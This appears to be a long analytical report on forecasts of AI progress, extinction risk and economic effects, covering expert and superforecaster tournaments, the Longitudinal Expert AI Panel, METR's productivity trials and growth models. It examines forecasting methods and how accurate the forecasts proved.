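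That difference seems to come from broader beliefs about how the world works. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theory. The project can't show how common either outlook is, because it included only 22 people, whom the organisers had chosen for their disagreement. It does suggest that more discussion of the same evidence won't settle the matter.

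### How the short-range forecasts turned out

If argument could not settle who was right, perhaps a track record could. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four results in AI:

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
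|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, the 57-subject test | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. On the Olympiad, the experts' 8.6% gives a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% gives 0.95. Both scores are poor, since 0 is the best possible and 1 the worst. If the ratios for all four results are multiplied together, the experts gave about 65 times as much probability to what happened as the superforecasters did. But multiplying treats the results as independent, and all four depended on the same burst of progress in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

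Climate technology, by contrast, progressed more slowly than both groups forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were closer to the outcomes for AI but further off for climate technology.

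*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not beat extending the trend.

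Participants' accuracy on short-range questions had close to zero correlation with their estimates of each long-term risk, so the organisers could not use it to judge whose long-range estimates to trust, as they had hoped to. The study had few questions and participants' scores were similar, so it could have missed a modest relationship. For now, though, neither side can claim that the better forecasters agree with it.

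An earlier result gives the sceptics only weak support. Hadshar found that participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the top fifth, which was only five people, had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the whole group. Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting one another's forecasts, which may just mean that they know one another well.

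More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Big Think quotes an estimate that it will take 10 to 20 years even to begin learning whether forecasters who are accurate over short periods are also accurate over long ones. Waiting will hardly help in judging the forecasts of extinction itself. Someone who gave extinction by 2100 a 3% chance gave survival 97%, and someone who gave extinction 0.38% gave survival 99.62%, so survival would favour the second forecaster by odds of only 1.03 to 1.

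### Whether governments should use these probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor called this tournament the most elaborate and best-executed exercise of its kind, but concluded that governments should not rely on its results. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they examine the possible grounds for such probabilities and reject each one.

The first is past experience. People have compared AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these comparisons shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Even a large body of relevant data may not be enough. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extends a pattern that researchers found in more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to an attack that kills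 everyone, and gets a probability of three in a billion over 50 years. But the largest attack in the data killed millions of times fewer people than extinction would, and a slight deviation from the pattern would change the answer a thousandfold.

A forecaster might instead work from a theory. Physics, for example, relates an asteroid's size to the damage it would do, and astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to rare large ones. There is no accepted theory of this kind for AI, because the outcome depends on future inventions and on how governments respond.

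That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on everyday questions is almost no evidence of skill with very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never goes below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold and hardly worsen their Brier score. By Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation, it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from the scores which forecaster is better.

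That figure overstates the problem because it assumes the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out and the number falls to tens of thousands. A test of only rare events would need far fewer questions. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, the estimates were probably too high, since a true rate of 1% would produce that result only 5% of the time. Researchers can therefore detect a general habit of exaggerating small risks, but they still can't tell whether someone who avoids it when forecasting floods and coups will also avoid it when forecasting AI risks.

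Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that reciprocal scoring can help. If there is little evidence to find, extra effort won't make forecasts more accurate, and the published medians now let future participants easily guess what others will say. They suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI could change everything are more likely to study it. They say that if any estimates deserve weight, the forecasting experts' do, because earlier research had found subject experts less accurate. The 2025 results do not support this preference, at least for AI, where subject experts did better.

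Their main point is political. A government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification that reasonable people can examine, and a number based on intuition does not provide one.

Hickman, who used to work for the Forecasting Research Institute, replies that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, but in vaguer words. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call some policies helpful "even if the risk is negligible", and readers may take "negligible" to mean anything from one in a hundred to one in a billion. Hickman also finds it useful to watch estimates change. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, newspapers published confident predictions that it would invade and equally confident ones that it wouldn't, while the combined forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December to 70%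 on 11 February.

The Ukraine example works for a question that resolves within months, but it does not show that a rising forecast of extinction would be as informative. Hickman also suggests putting less trust in people's views on the dangers of AI if its progress keeps surprising them. That is reasonable, but in the tournament accuracy was not associated with any particular view of the long-term risk.

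Numbers can also expose inconsistencies that words such as "tiny" and "unlikely" can hide, as a hypothetical case of Hickman's unintentionally shows. Someone puts the risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after a huge AI-assisted cyberattack, which they give a 1% chance. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already comes to one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate.

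A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises what is probably the most serious problem with it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, and the reader asks how they can know this if nobody can estimate that risk. Their partial defence is that the burden of proof lies with those who want to limit freedom. This is a sensible rule for deciding who must justify a ban with serious drawbacks, but it does not make a low estimate more reliable than a high one, and it has little force against precautions with few drawbacks. One of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration even thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance.

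Both sides pay too little attention to how much a given policy would change the risk, which is what a government most needs to know. Karger and colleagues designed reciprocal scoring partly for this purpose. They asked superforecasters to estimate deaths from COVID-19 as things stood and again assuming the government immediately adopted a certain policy, then took the difference as the policy's effect. The assumption of immediate adoption matters because forecasters who hear only that a mask mandate has passed may infer that the epidemic is bad and predict more deaths, even if they think masks save lives. The main extinction questions in the 2022 tournament did not compare policies in this way, so we cannot infer from a probability of 3% whether a licensing law, for example, would reduce it to 2% or leave it unchanged.

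### Averaging a divided panel

Anyone who wants a single figure from a panel also has to choose how to combine its answers. When people roughly agree, the choice makes little difference. Suppose instead that half a panel says 0.1% and the other half says 10%. The arithmetic mean is

(0.1% + 10%) / 2 = 5.05%

The geometric mean multiplies the two values and takes the square root:

√(0.1% × 10%) = 1%

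The same answers thus give one result five times as high as the other, and nobody on the panel believes either. The choice also matters for the groups in the tournament and its follow-up, as the last two rows here show:

| One half says | The other half says | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 5.05% | 1% |
| 0.0001% | 10% | 5.00% | 0.03% |
| 0.38% (superforecasters, extinction) | 3% (AI experts, extinction) | 1.69% | 1.07% |
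| 0.12% (sceptics, existential catastrophe) | 20% (concerned group, existential catastrophe) | 10.06% | 1.5% |

The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the high answers. When the low half of the panel cuts its estimate a thousandfold, as in the second row, it barely changes, but the geometric mean falls about 30-fold. A single answer of zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero, whatever the other answers were.

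The tournament's organisers reported medians, which ignore how extreme the outlying answers are. But a median is unstable when a panel splits into two camps of similar size. If eleven members of a 21-person panel answer 0.1% and the other ten answer 10%, the median is 0.1%, and replacing one low forecaster with a high one raises it to 10%. The published figure could then depend on who accepted the invitation or which experts dropped out.

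Whether the arithmetic or geometric mean is better depends on why people disagree. If one camp is right about how the world works and the other is wrong, and a minister thinks each is equally likely to be right, the rules of probability give the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean makes more sense if every answer is a rough estimate of the same quantity, with errors that multiply. titotal notes that such errors arise when people estimate a risk by multiplying the probabilities of several uncertain steps. In the adversarial collaboration, the two sides started from different views of how the world works, so the disagreement about AI looks more like the first case.

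Nobody can test either averaging rule on extinction, so a panel should at least publish its full range of answers. A minister could then see how much a decision depends on the choice of rule. If a safety measure is worth its cost only when the risk is above 2%, the answers from the panel that split between 0.1% and 10% would justify it under the arithmetic mean but not the geometric mean.

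## Polling experts repeatedly: the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The 2022 tournament recorded opinions just before ChatGPT came out, and many participants probably changed their minds soon afterwards. In June 2025 its organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, began polling a standing group of experts about once a month. They plan to continue for at least three years to see how the experts' views change and how accurate their forecasts turn out to be.

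### Who the panellists are and what they answer

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one survey in the first three waves: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. For comparison, the institute also polls 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

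The institute looked for experts a government would likely consult, but only about 7% of the people on its lists completed a survey. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who responded, while employees of leading AI labs made up 18% of those invited and 8% of those who responded. The team weighted the answers to correct for this, and the main results hardly changed. But weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. For example, people who expect a lot from AI may be more willing to answer questions about it every month.

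Each wave has five or six questions, with background data and written rules for deciding the answer later. When the answer is a quantity, panellists give three figures, which they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, and the institute adds prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations. Most earlier surveys of AI experts either paid nothing or paid the same amount however good the forecasts were.

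The three figures let the team separate two sources of spread:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' average forecasts

The first term reflects how unsure each expert is, and the second reflects how much the experts disagree with each other. Across all questions of this kind, the first term made up 49% of the total and the second 51%. A chart that shows only the experts' best guesses therefore leaves out about half the uncertainty.

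### What the panel expects

| Forecast | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 18% | 9% to 30% |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030 | 75% | 60% to about 90% |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% |
| The same by 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% |
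| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 10% to 50% |

The public expected less progress, with medians of 10% for work hours and 50% for FrontierMath. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less. Murphy and colleagues found few differences between the four kinds of expert, even though economists have a reputation for doubting AI and company staff for overselling it.

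The institute asked long-range questions again in the panel's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

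Someone who held all the median expert's views would give AGI by 2050 a probability of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so 2050 is not the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. That person's probability would reach 50% only around 2057, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%.

Panellists also forecast when an AI agent would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours on METR's software tasks. The experts' median was 2030, the superforecasters' 2028 and the public's 2037. On this question, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, the opposite of the pattern in 2022.

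Because 264 experts and superforecasters had also answered the first wave, the institute could measure how their views had changed in nine months. They rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people changed their rating by less than one point, and 11% lowered it by more than one point.

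### How the forecasts compare with events

When the panel made its FrontierMath forecast, the best model had solved 19% of the problems. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives a score of 88%, already well above the median forecast for the end of 2030. But the comparison depends on which problems the score covers. The panellists forecast the score on Tiers 1 to 3 as they stood in April 2025. The institute told them to leave out the harder Tier 4, which was still being prepared.

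Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, released a second version of the benchmark in June 2026. According to Digital Applied (2026), Epoch corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed five, and Tier 4 now has 43 problems. If the 88% covers all 338 problems, the model solved about 297. Even if those include every Tier 4 problem, it solved about 254 of the other 295, or 86%. If the 88% covers Tier 4 alone, the model did that well on the hardest problems. The forecast looks too low on any of these readings.

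The corrections are a bigger complication than the tiers. The institute's rules call for a test on the original problems if Epoch AI changes them, and a model that gives the right answer loses the mark if the answer key is wrong. If a third of the corrected problems had wrong keys, a perfect model would score 86% on the original set. If two-thirds did, it would score 73%, and the 75% forecast would be out of reach however good the models became. (OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath, also has exclusive access to some of the problems, as Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) notes. The institute can adjust the result if it finds that a model trained on them.)

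The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematics problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one in 25 years, so a 20% chance that AI would help solve another by 2030 was a fairly bold forecast. The panel's survey on this question closed on 15 September 2025. On 8 September 2026, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on whether the equations of fluid flow can break down.

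The median expert's forecast of 60% for 2040 gives a respectable Brier score of 0.16. The median forecast of 20% for 2030 gives 0.64, and the 25th-percentile forecast of 10% gives 0.81. The experts were broadly right that AI would do this, but it took less than a year, when the median expert thought it would probably take more than five.

AI progress overtook two other forecasts even sooner. In the eighth wave, experts and superforecasters expected the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be about three and a half hours, up from one and a half. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. If the 80% horizon is still a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizon, the 50% horizon of a working week reported in November implies an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours, about what the median expert had expected in 2030. The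 official answer also depends on which models METR tests. METR warns that its published list is not a complete record of the most capable models, and by August 2026 the list had no figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

At the end of 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. This result is less impressive than it looks because, as a reader pointed out, the test had only 15 such problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and four earlier models had solved three between them.

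These errors are all in the same direction, but they come only from mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and models have improved fastest. They are weak evidence about the panel's forecasts of drug sales or working hours, which could still prove too high.

Strict scoring rules also produce odd results. In the ninth wave, experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, though that distinction might not matter to a company that had just lost its foreign customers.

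### The error in the "rapid progress" result

The panel's most widely quoted result came from a question about three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer. In the "slow" one, AI is a capable assistant. Murphy and colleagues first wrote that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* likewise presented the 23% as the odds the experts gave to the technology leaders' timeline.

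But the institute had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists" would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, so the answers are predicted shares of votes rather than probabilities that each scenario will happen. Similarly, an election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think that candidate almost certain to win.

Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a probability p. If it happens, a share a of the panel will choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, a share b will choose it anyway. The expected share is

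p × a + (1 − p) × b

If p is 20%, a is 90% and b is 10%, the average share is 26%. A panellist who reported the most likely share instead would say 10%, because progress probably won't be rapid. Readers also can't calculate p from the published 23% alone. If a is 90% and b is 10%, p is about 16%, but if a is 70% and b is 2%, p is about 31%.

Readers noticed the mistake within weeks of publication, and the institute corrected the report. It now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The new wording matches the question, but some respondents may have misunderstood the question and given their probability of the rapid scenario instead. The description of the scenarios ran to several pages, and one superforecaster on the panel later admitted to misreading it.

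The institute asked about votes because anyone can count them, whereas nobody could score a direct forecast if people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. That is a fair reason to include the question, but a government wants to know what experts think will happen. The institute could also have asked for a direct probability and left it unscored.

A second problem with the summary is that Murphy and colleagues described the slow scenario as a plateau "at close-to-current levels", although it includes considerable progress from mid-2025. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Panellists also had to choose the closest of the three scenarios, so anyone who expected even less progress would have chosen "slow" too.

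In later waves, the institute asked experts what would follow if AI progress by 2030 matched the slow or the rapid scenario. In the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress was slow, and 10% if it was rapid. The tenth wave covered benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 is 85 years after slow progress and 95 after rapid progress. The median forecast for annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 is 1.65 million after slow progress and 500,000 after rapid progress. Most groups expected life satisfaction to stay about the same in either case.

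These questions are clearer, but the differences between the forecasts don't necessarily show the effects of speeding AI up. A world with rapid progress might also have richer governments or weaker regulation, and panellists may have taken that into account in their answers.

### Dates that depend on the wording

Wording had already been a problem in the best-known earlier series of expert surveys, which Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts began in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% date was 2116 when another version of the question asked when machines could fully automate every occupation.

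An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date given for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, but it was 69 years later. The respondents cannot have worked out both dates from one consistent view of how automation will proceed. Perhaps "tasks" made them think of separate pieces of work a computer could do, while "occupations" made them think of nurses and judges.

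Researchers also gave earlier dates when Grace's team asked for the year in which an event would reach a given probability than when it asked for the probability by a given year. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the combined date moved from 2060 to 2047 for tasks and from 2164 to 2116 for occupations.

The new panel's detailed definitions reduce this problem but don't remove it. In its summary of the eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute gives the 90th-percentile definition of AGI in the main text, but a footnote describes a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work. A reader who relies on the footnote will think the experts were forecasting a more capable system than they were. The panellists were also forecasting the date of a vote, which may come years after the system itself if the voters are slow to agree.

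### Six years of progress in two

The institute also worked with METR on a pilot study of whether AI could greatly accelerate its own development. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) surveyed eight experts with experience of forecasting AI and ten superforecasters. They estimated the chance that effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would grow as much in a two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023. For example, if it had grown tenfold a year over those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year over the two. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

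The two groups' forecasts were much closer when they were asked to assume that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median was then 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%. Nearly all of the change came from the superforecasters, so the experts either already expected AI to reach that level or thought it would make little difference to the pace. Success on day-long research tasks would have given both groups little new information, because many of them already expected it by 2027.

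The superforecasters and experts remained far apart on what acceleration would do to the world. As in 2022, they disagreed more about the technology's consequences than about the technology itself. The researchers asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy use in a single year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. For each event, the superforecasters' median forecast was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took such acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were divided on that and expected physical limits and human intervention to slow its effects.

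With so few participants, one or two different recruits could have changed these medians a good deal. METR calls the results only suggestive, and some participants' estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science. The answer will come fairly soon, because a two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by January 2027. METR later found that abilities inside Anthropic improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. This makes the 20% look more reasonable than the 8%, but it doesn't settle the matter because it covers one company and a different starting period.

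### What more panellists and more waves can add

None of the panellists can predict from theory what the next generation of models will do. They also have no agreed model for extrapolating from past progress, so experts who had seen much the same evidence reached different conclusions. In their written explanations, one expert looked at the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release and saw no reason to expect rapid progress in the next five years. Another called the progress over the same few years immense and thought that highly autonomous systems could follow.

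Adding more people helps only with the errors that they don't share. Suppose each forecast has a shared error with standard deviation s and an individual error with standard deviation v. The average of n forecasts then has a typical error of

√(s² + v²/n)

If s is 10 percentage points and v is 20, one forecaster's typical error is about 22 points, the average of ten has an error of about 12, and the average of 339 has an error of just over 10. Adding more panellists would never bring it below 10. Disagreement among the panellists doesn't reveal the shared error, because that error shifts every forecast by the same amount. The similar answers from computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists could mean that they are all roughly right, or that they all rely on the same few charts.

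Repeated polling can expose a shared error once outcomes are known. After the results on mathematics and programming, a sensible reader would adjust the panel's next forecast for a similar test upward. Repeated polling can also show whether panellists learn fast enough. If people make full use of what they know, nobody should be able to predict which way they will revise their forecasts. If their expectations of AI rise in wave after wave, they should have raised them further at the start. The rise between the first and eighth waves is only one increase, so it is too early to call it a pattern.

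The forecasters' explanations are also useful, because people with different beliefs can make the same forecast. In the fifth wave, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a forecasting test, by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert expected. The institute's summary called the superforecasters the "most bullish" group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that many of them expected an early win for reasons that had little to do with AI's forecasting skill. The human score dates from 2024, many of the questions concern weather, sport and financial data, and so many AI systems take the test that one may beat the score by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in playing down AI's success, but the same objections appear in the institute's own full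 report.

Polling is least useful for effects that nobody has thought of. The institute looks for new topics by asking panellists open questions. In the first wave, it asked them to list AI's main cognitive limitations, then turned common answers into forecasting questions for the second wave. Choosing common answers favours concerns that many experts already share. If one panellist had suggested in early 2025 that training a model on insecure code might make it praise Hitler, the idea would probably have been too unusual to become a question.

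## Forecasting productivity and economic growth

The experts on the panels mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests of mathematics and programming. But the experts METR asked about real programming work overestimated how much AI would speed it up.

### A randomised trial with experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. The 16 developers maintained large open-source projects, on which they had worked for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI,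 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

METR fixed the tasks before randomly assigning them because people using AI can submit more lines or pieces of code without getting more work done. It also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and paid them for accurate forecasts. The table applies each answer to a task that takes an hour without AI.

| Source | Change in time with AI | Time for a one-hour task |
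|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

The developers were good at forecasting how long their tasks would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they misjudged AI's effect, and even after months of using it, they still thought it had saved them time. This is a reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

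Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew the code very well, and the projects were large, averaging more than a million lines of code. The AI was also unreliable (developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions) and lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. The researchers warned that people working on small or unfamiliar projects might well be faster with AI. The size of the effect was uncertain because the study had so few developers, and the confidence interval ranged from 2% to 39% more time.

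METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and by 4% for the new recruits, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks both results probably understate the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, especially as METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

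Suppose a developer's tasks are equally long, and AI halves the time for a third of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 17% of the total time, but a trial will show no saving if the developer keeps that third out of it. Developers who run several AI agents at once also find it hard to say how long each task took. METR's *February 2026 progress report* concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, assigned tasks, and trials in which each person works either always or never with AI.

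The experts' forecast of 38% or 39% was wrong in early 2025. It may have become more accurate since, but nobody has a good measurement to check it against.

### Why growth forecasts differ so widely

To forecast growth for the whole economy, a forecaster has to estimate how many tasks AI will take over and how much more productive AI will make each one. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares 14 forecasts and their assumptions. The five below are from the economists Daron Acemoglu; Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel; and Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh; the bank Goldman Sachs; and Epoch AI, whose model is called GATE. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output for a given amount of labour and capital, while labour productivity is output per hour of work.

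| Forecast | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | TFP growth 0.07 points a year higher | Firms profitably automate 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | TFP growth 0.68 points a year higher | Acemoglu's formula with larger inputs |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | Labour productivity growth almost 1.5 points a year higher | AI can do a quarter of work tasks, and most firms adopt it |
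| Korinek and Suh (2024) | Economic growth of 18% a year | Machines can do every task within 20 years |
| GATE (2025) | Economic growth of 30% a year by 2035 | Huge investment in computing automates most tasks |

Acemoglu's calculation is a multiplication:

rise in TFP = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

He takes 20% of American tasks as exposed to AI and assumes that firms can profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, which gives 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of all tasks. On each of these, AI saves 27% of the labour cost. Labour is only part of the total cost, about 57% judging by his result, so the overall saving is about 15.4%. The rise in TFP is therefore

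4.6% × 15.4% = 0.71%

over the whole decade. Acemoglu then lowers this to less than 0.53%, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn and AI will probably save less on harder ones.

Even if firms automated every exposed task, the same formula would give only 3.1% over the decade. According to MIT Sloan, Acemoglu thinks the estimate would rise considerably only if AI affected more tasks or made new discoveries, such as drugs or materials. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a commentary, objects that a paper about AI's effect on the whole economy should not leave out research. It argues that even a modest change in how scientists work could double the growth rate of productivity. This is a strong objection to treating 0.71% as an upper limit, but much weaker evidence for any particular higher figure.

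Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023), whose forecast is also in Cunningham's review, suppose that AI makes mental work 30% more productive and that such work accounts for 60% of the economy. Multiplying these gives a gain of 18%, about 25 times Acemoglu's. They also add a percentage point a year for faster innovation, which continues after the one-off gain is complete.

At Goldman Sachs, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues went through a database of more than 900 occupations. They judged that AI could do 13 of its 39 types of work activity, up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty, and excluded jobs done mainly outdoors or by physical labour. That came to a quarter of all work tasks, or between about 15% and 35% under other assumptions about AI's abilities. By their estimate, labour productivity would rise by about 15% in ten years, roughly 21 times Acemoglu's figure for TFP. The larger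 share of tasks accounts for a factor of five. Most of the rest comes from larger gains per task, as workers put the time they save to good use and those who lose their jobs find new ones. (The two measures also differ, since labour productivity tends to rise more than TFP.)

The ten-year period in Goldman Sachs's forecast begins only after widespread adoption, and the bank's economists said it was hard to predict when that would happen. They soon published a lower estimate in *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, which forecasts that AI will add 0.4 percentage points to American growth by 2034. The bank warned that barriers to adoption could delay the gains (quoted in The National, October 2023). The economists had cut their forecast, but they still thought AI could automate about a quarter of tasks in rich countries.

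Models of full automation give far higher figures because they remove the need for human labour. Suppose machines do a share *a* of the work for free, people move to the rest, and the economy needs all the tasks in fixed proportions. Output can then rise to at most

1 / (1 − a)

times its old level. That is double when machines do half the work, tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%, with no limit once they do everything. The last few tasks therefore matter enormously. In Korinek and Suh's main scenario, machines can do every task within 20 years, and growth rises to 18% a year while wages fall by about 85%. In another of their scenarios, some tasks always remain too complex for machines, and people continue to do them.

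GATE also assumes that society invests whatever would make people best off in the long run. In the model, this came to about $25 trillion for 2025, roughly 30 times the annual rate of US spending on data centres and their equipment in late 2026. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, does not expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years. The model shows what could follow from rapid automation and investment, but it gives little reason to expect that either will happen.

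### What economists expect if AI progress is rapid

These forecasts mix the question of how capable AI will become with the question of how a given level of ability will affect the economy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked the two questions separately. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published the study in March 2026, and the National Bureau of Economic Research also issued it as a working paper.

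The researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. About 3% of the experts they contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, but weighting the answers to correct for this changed little.

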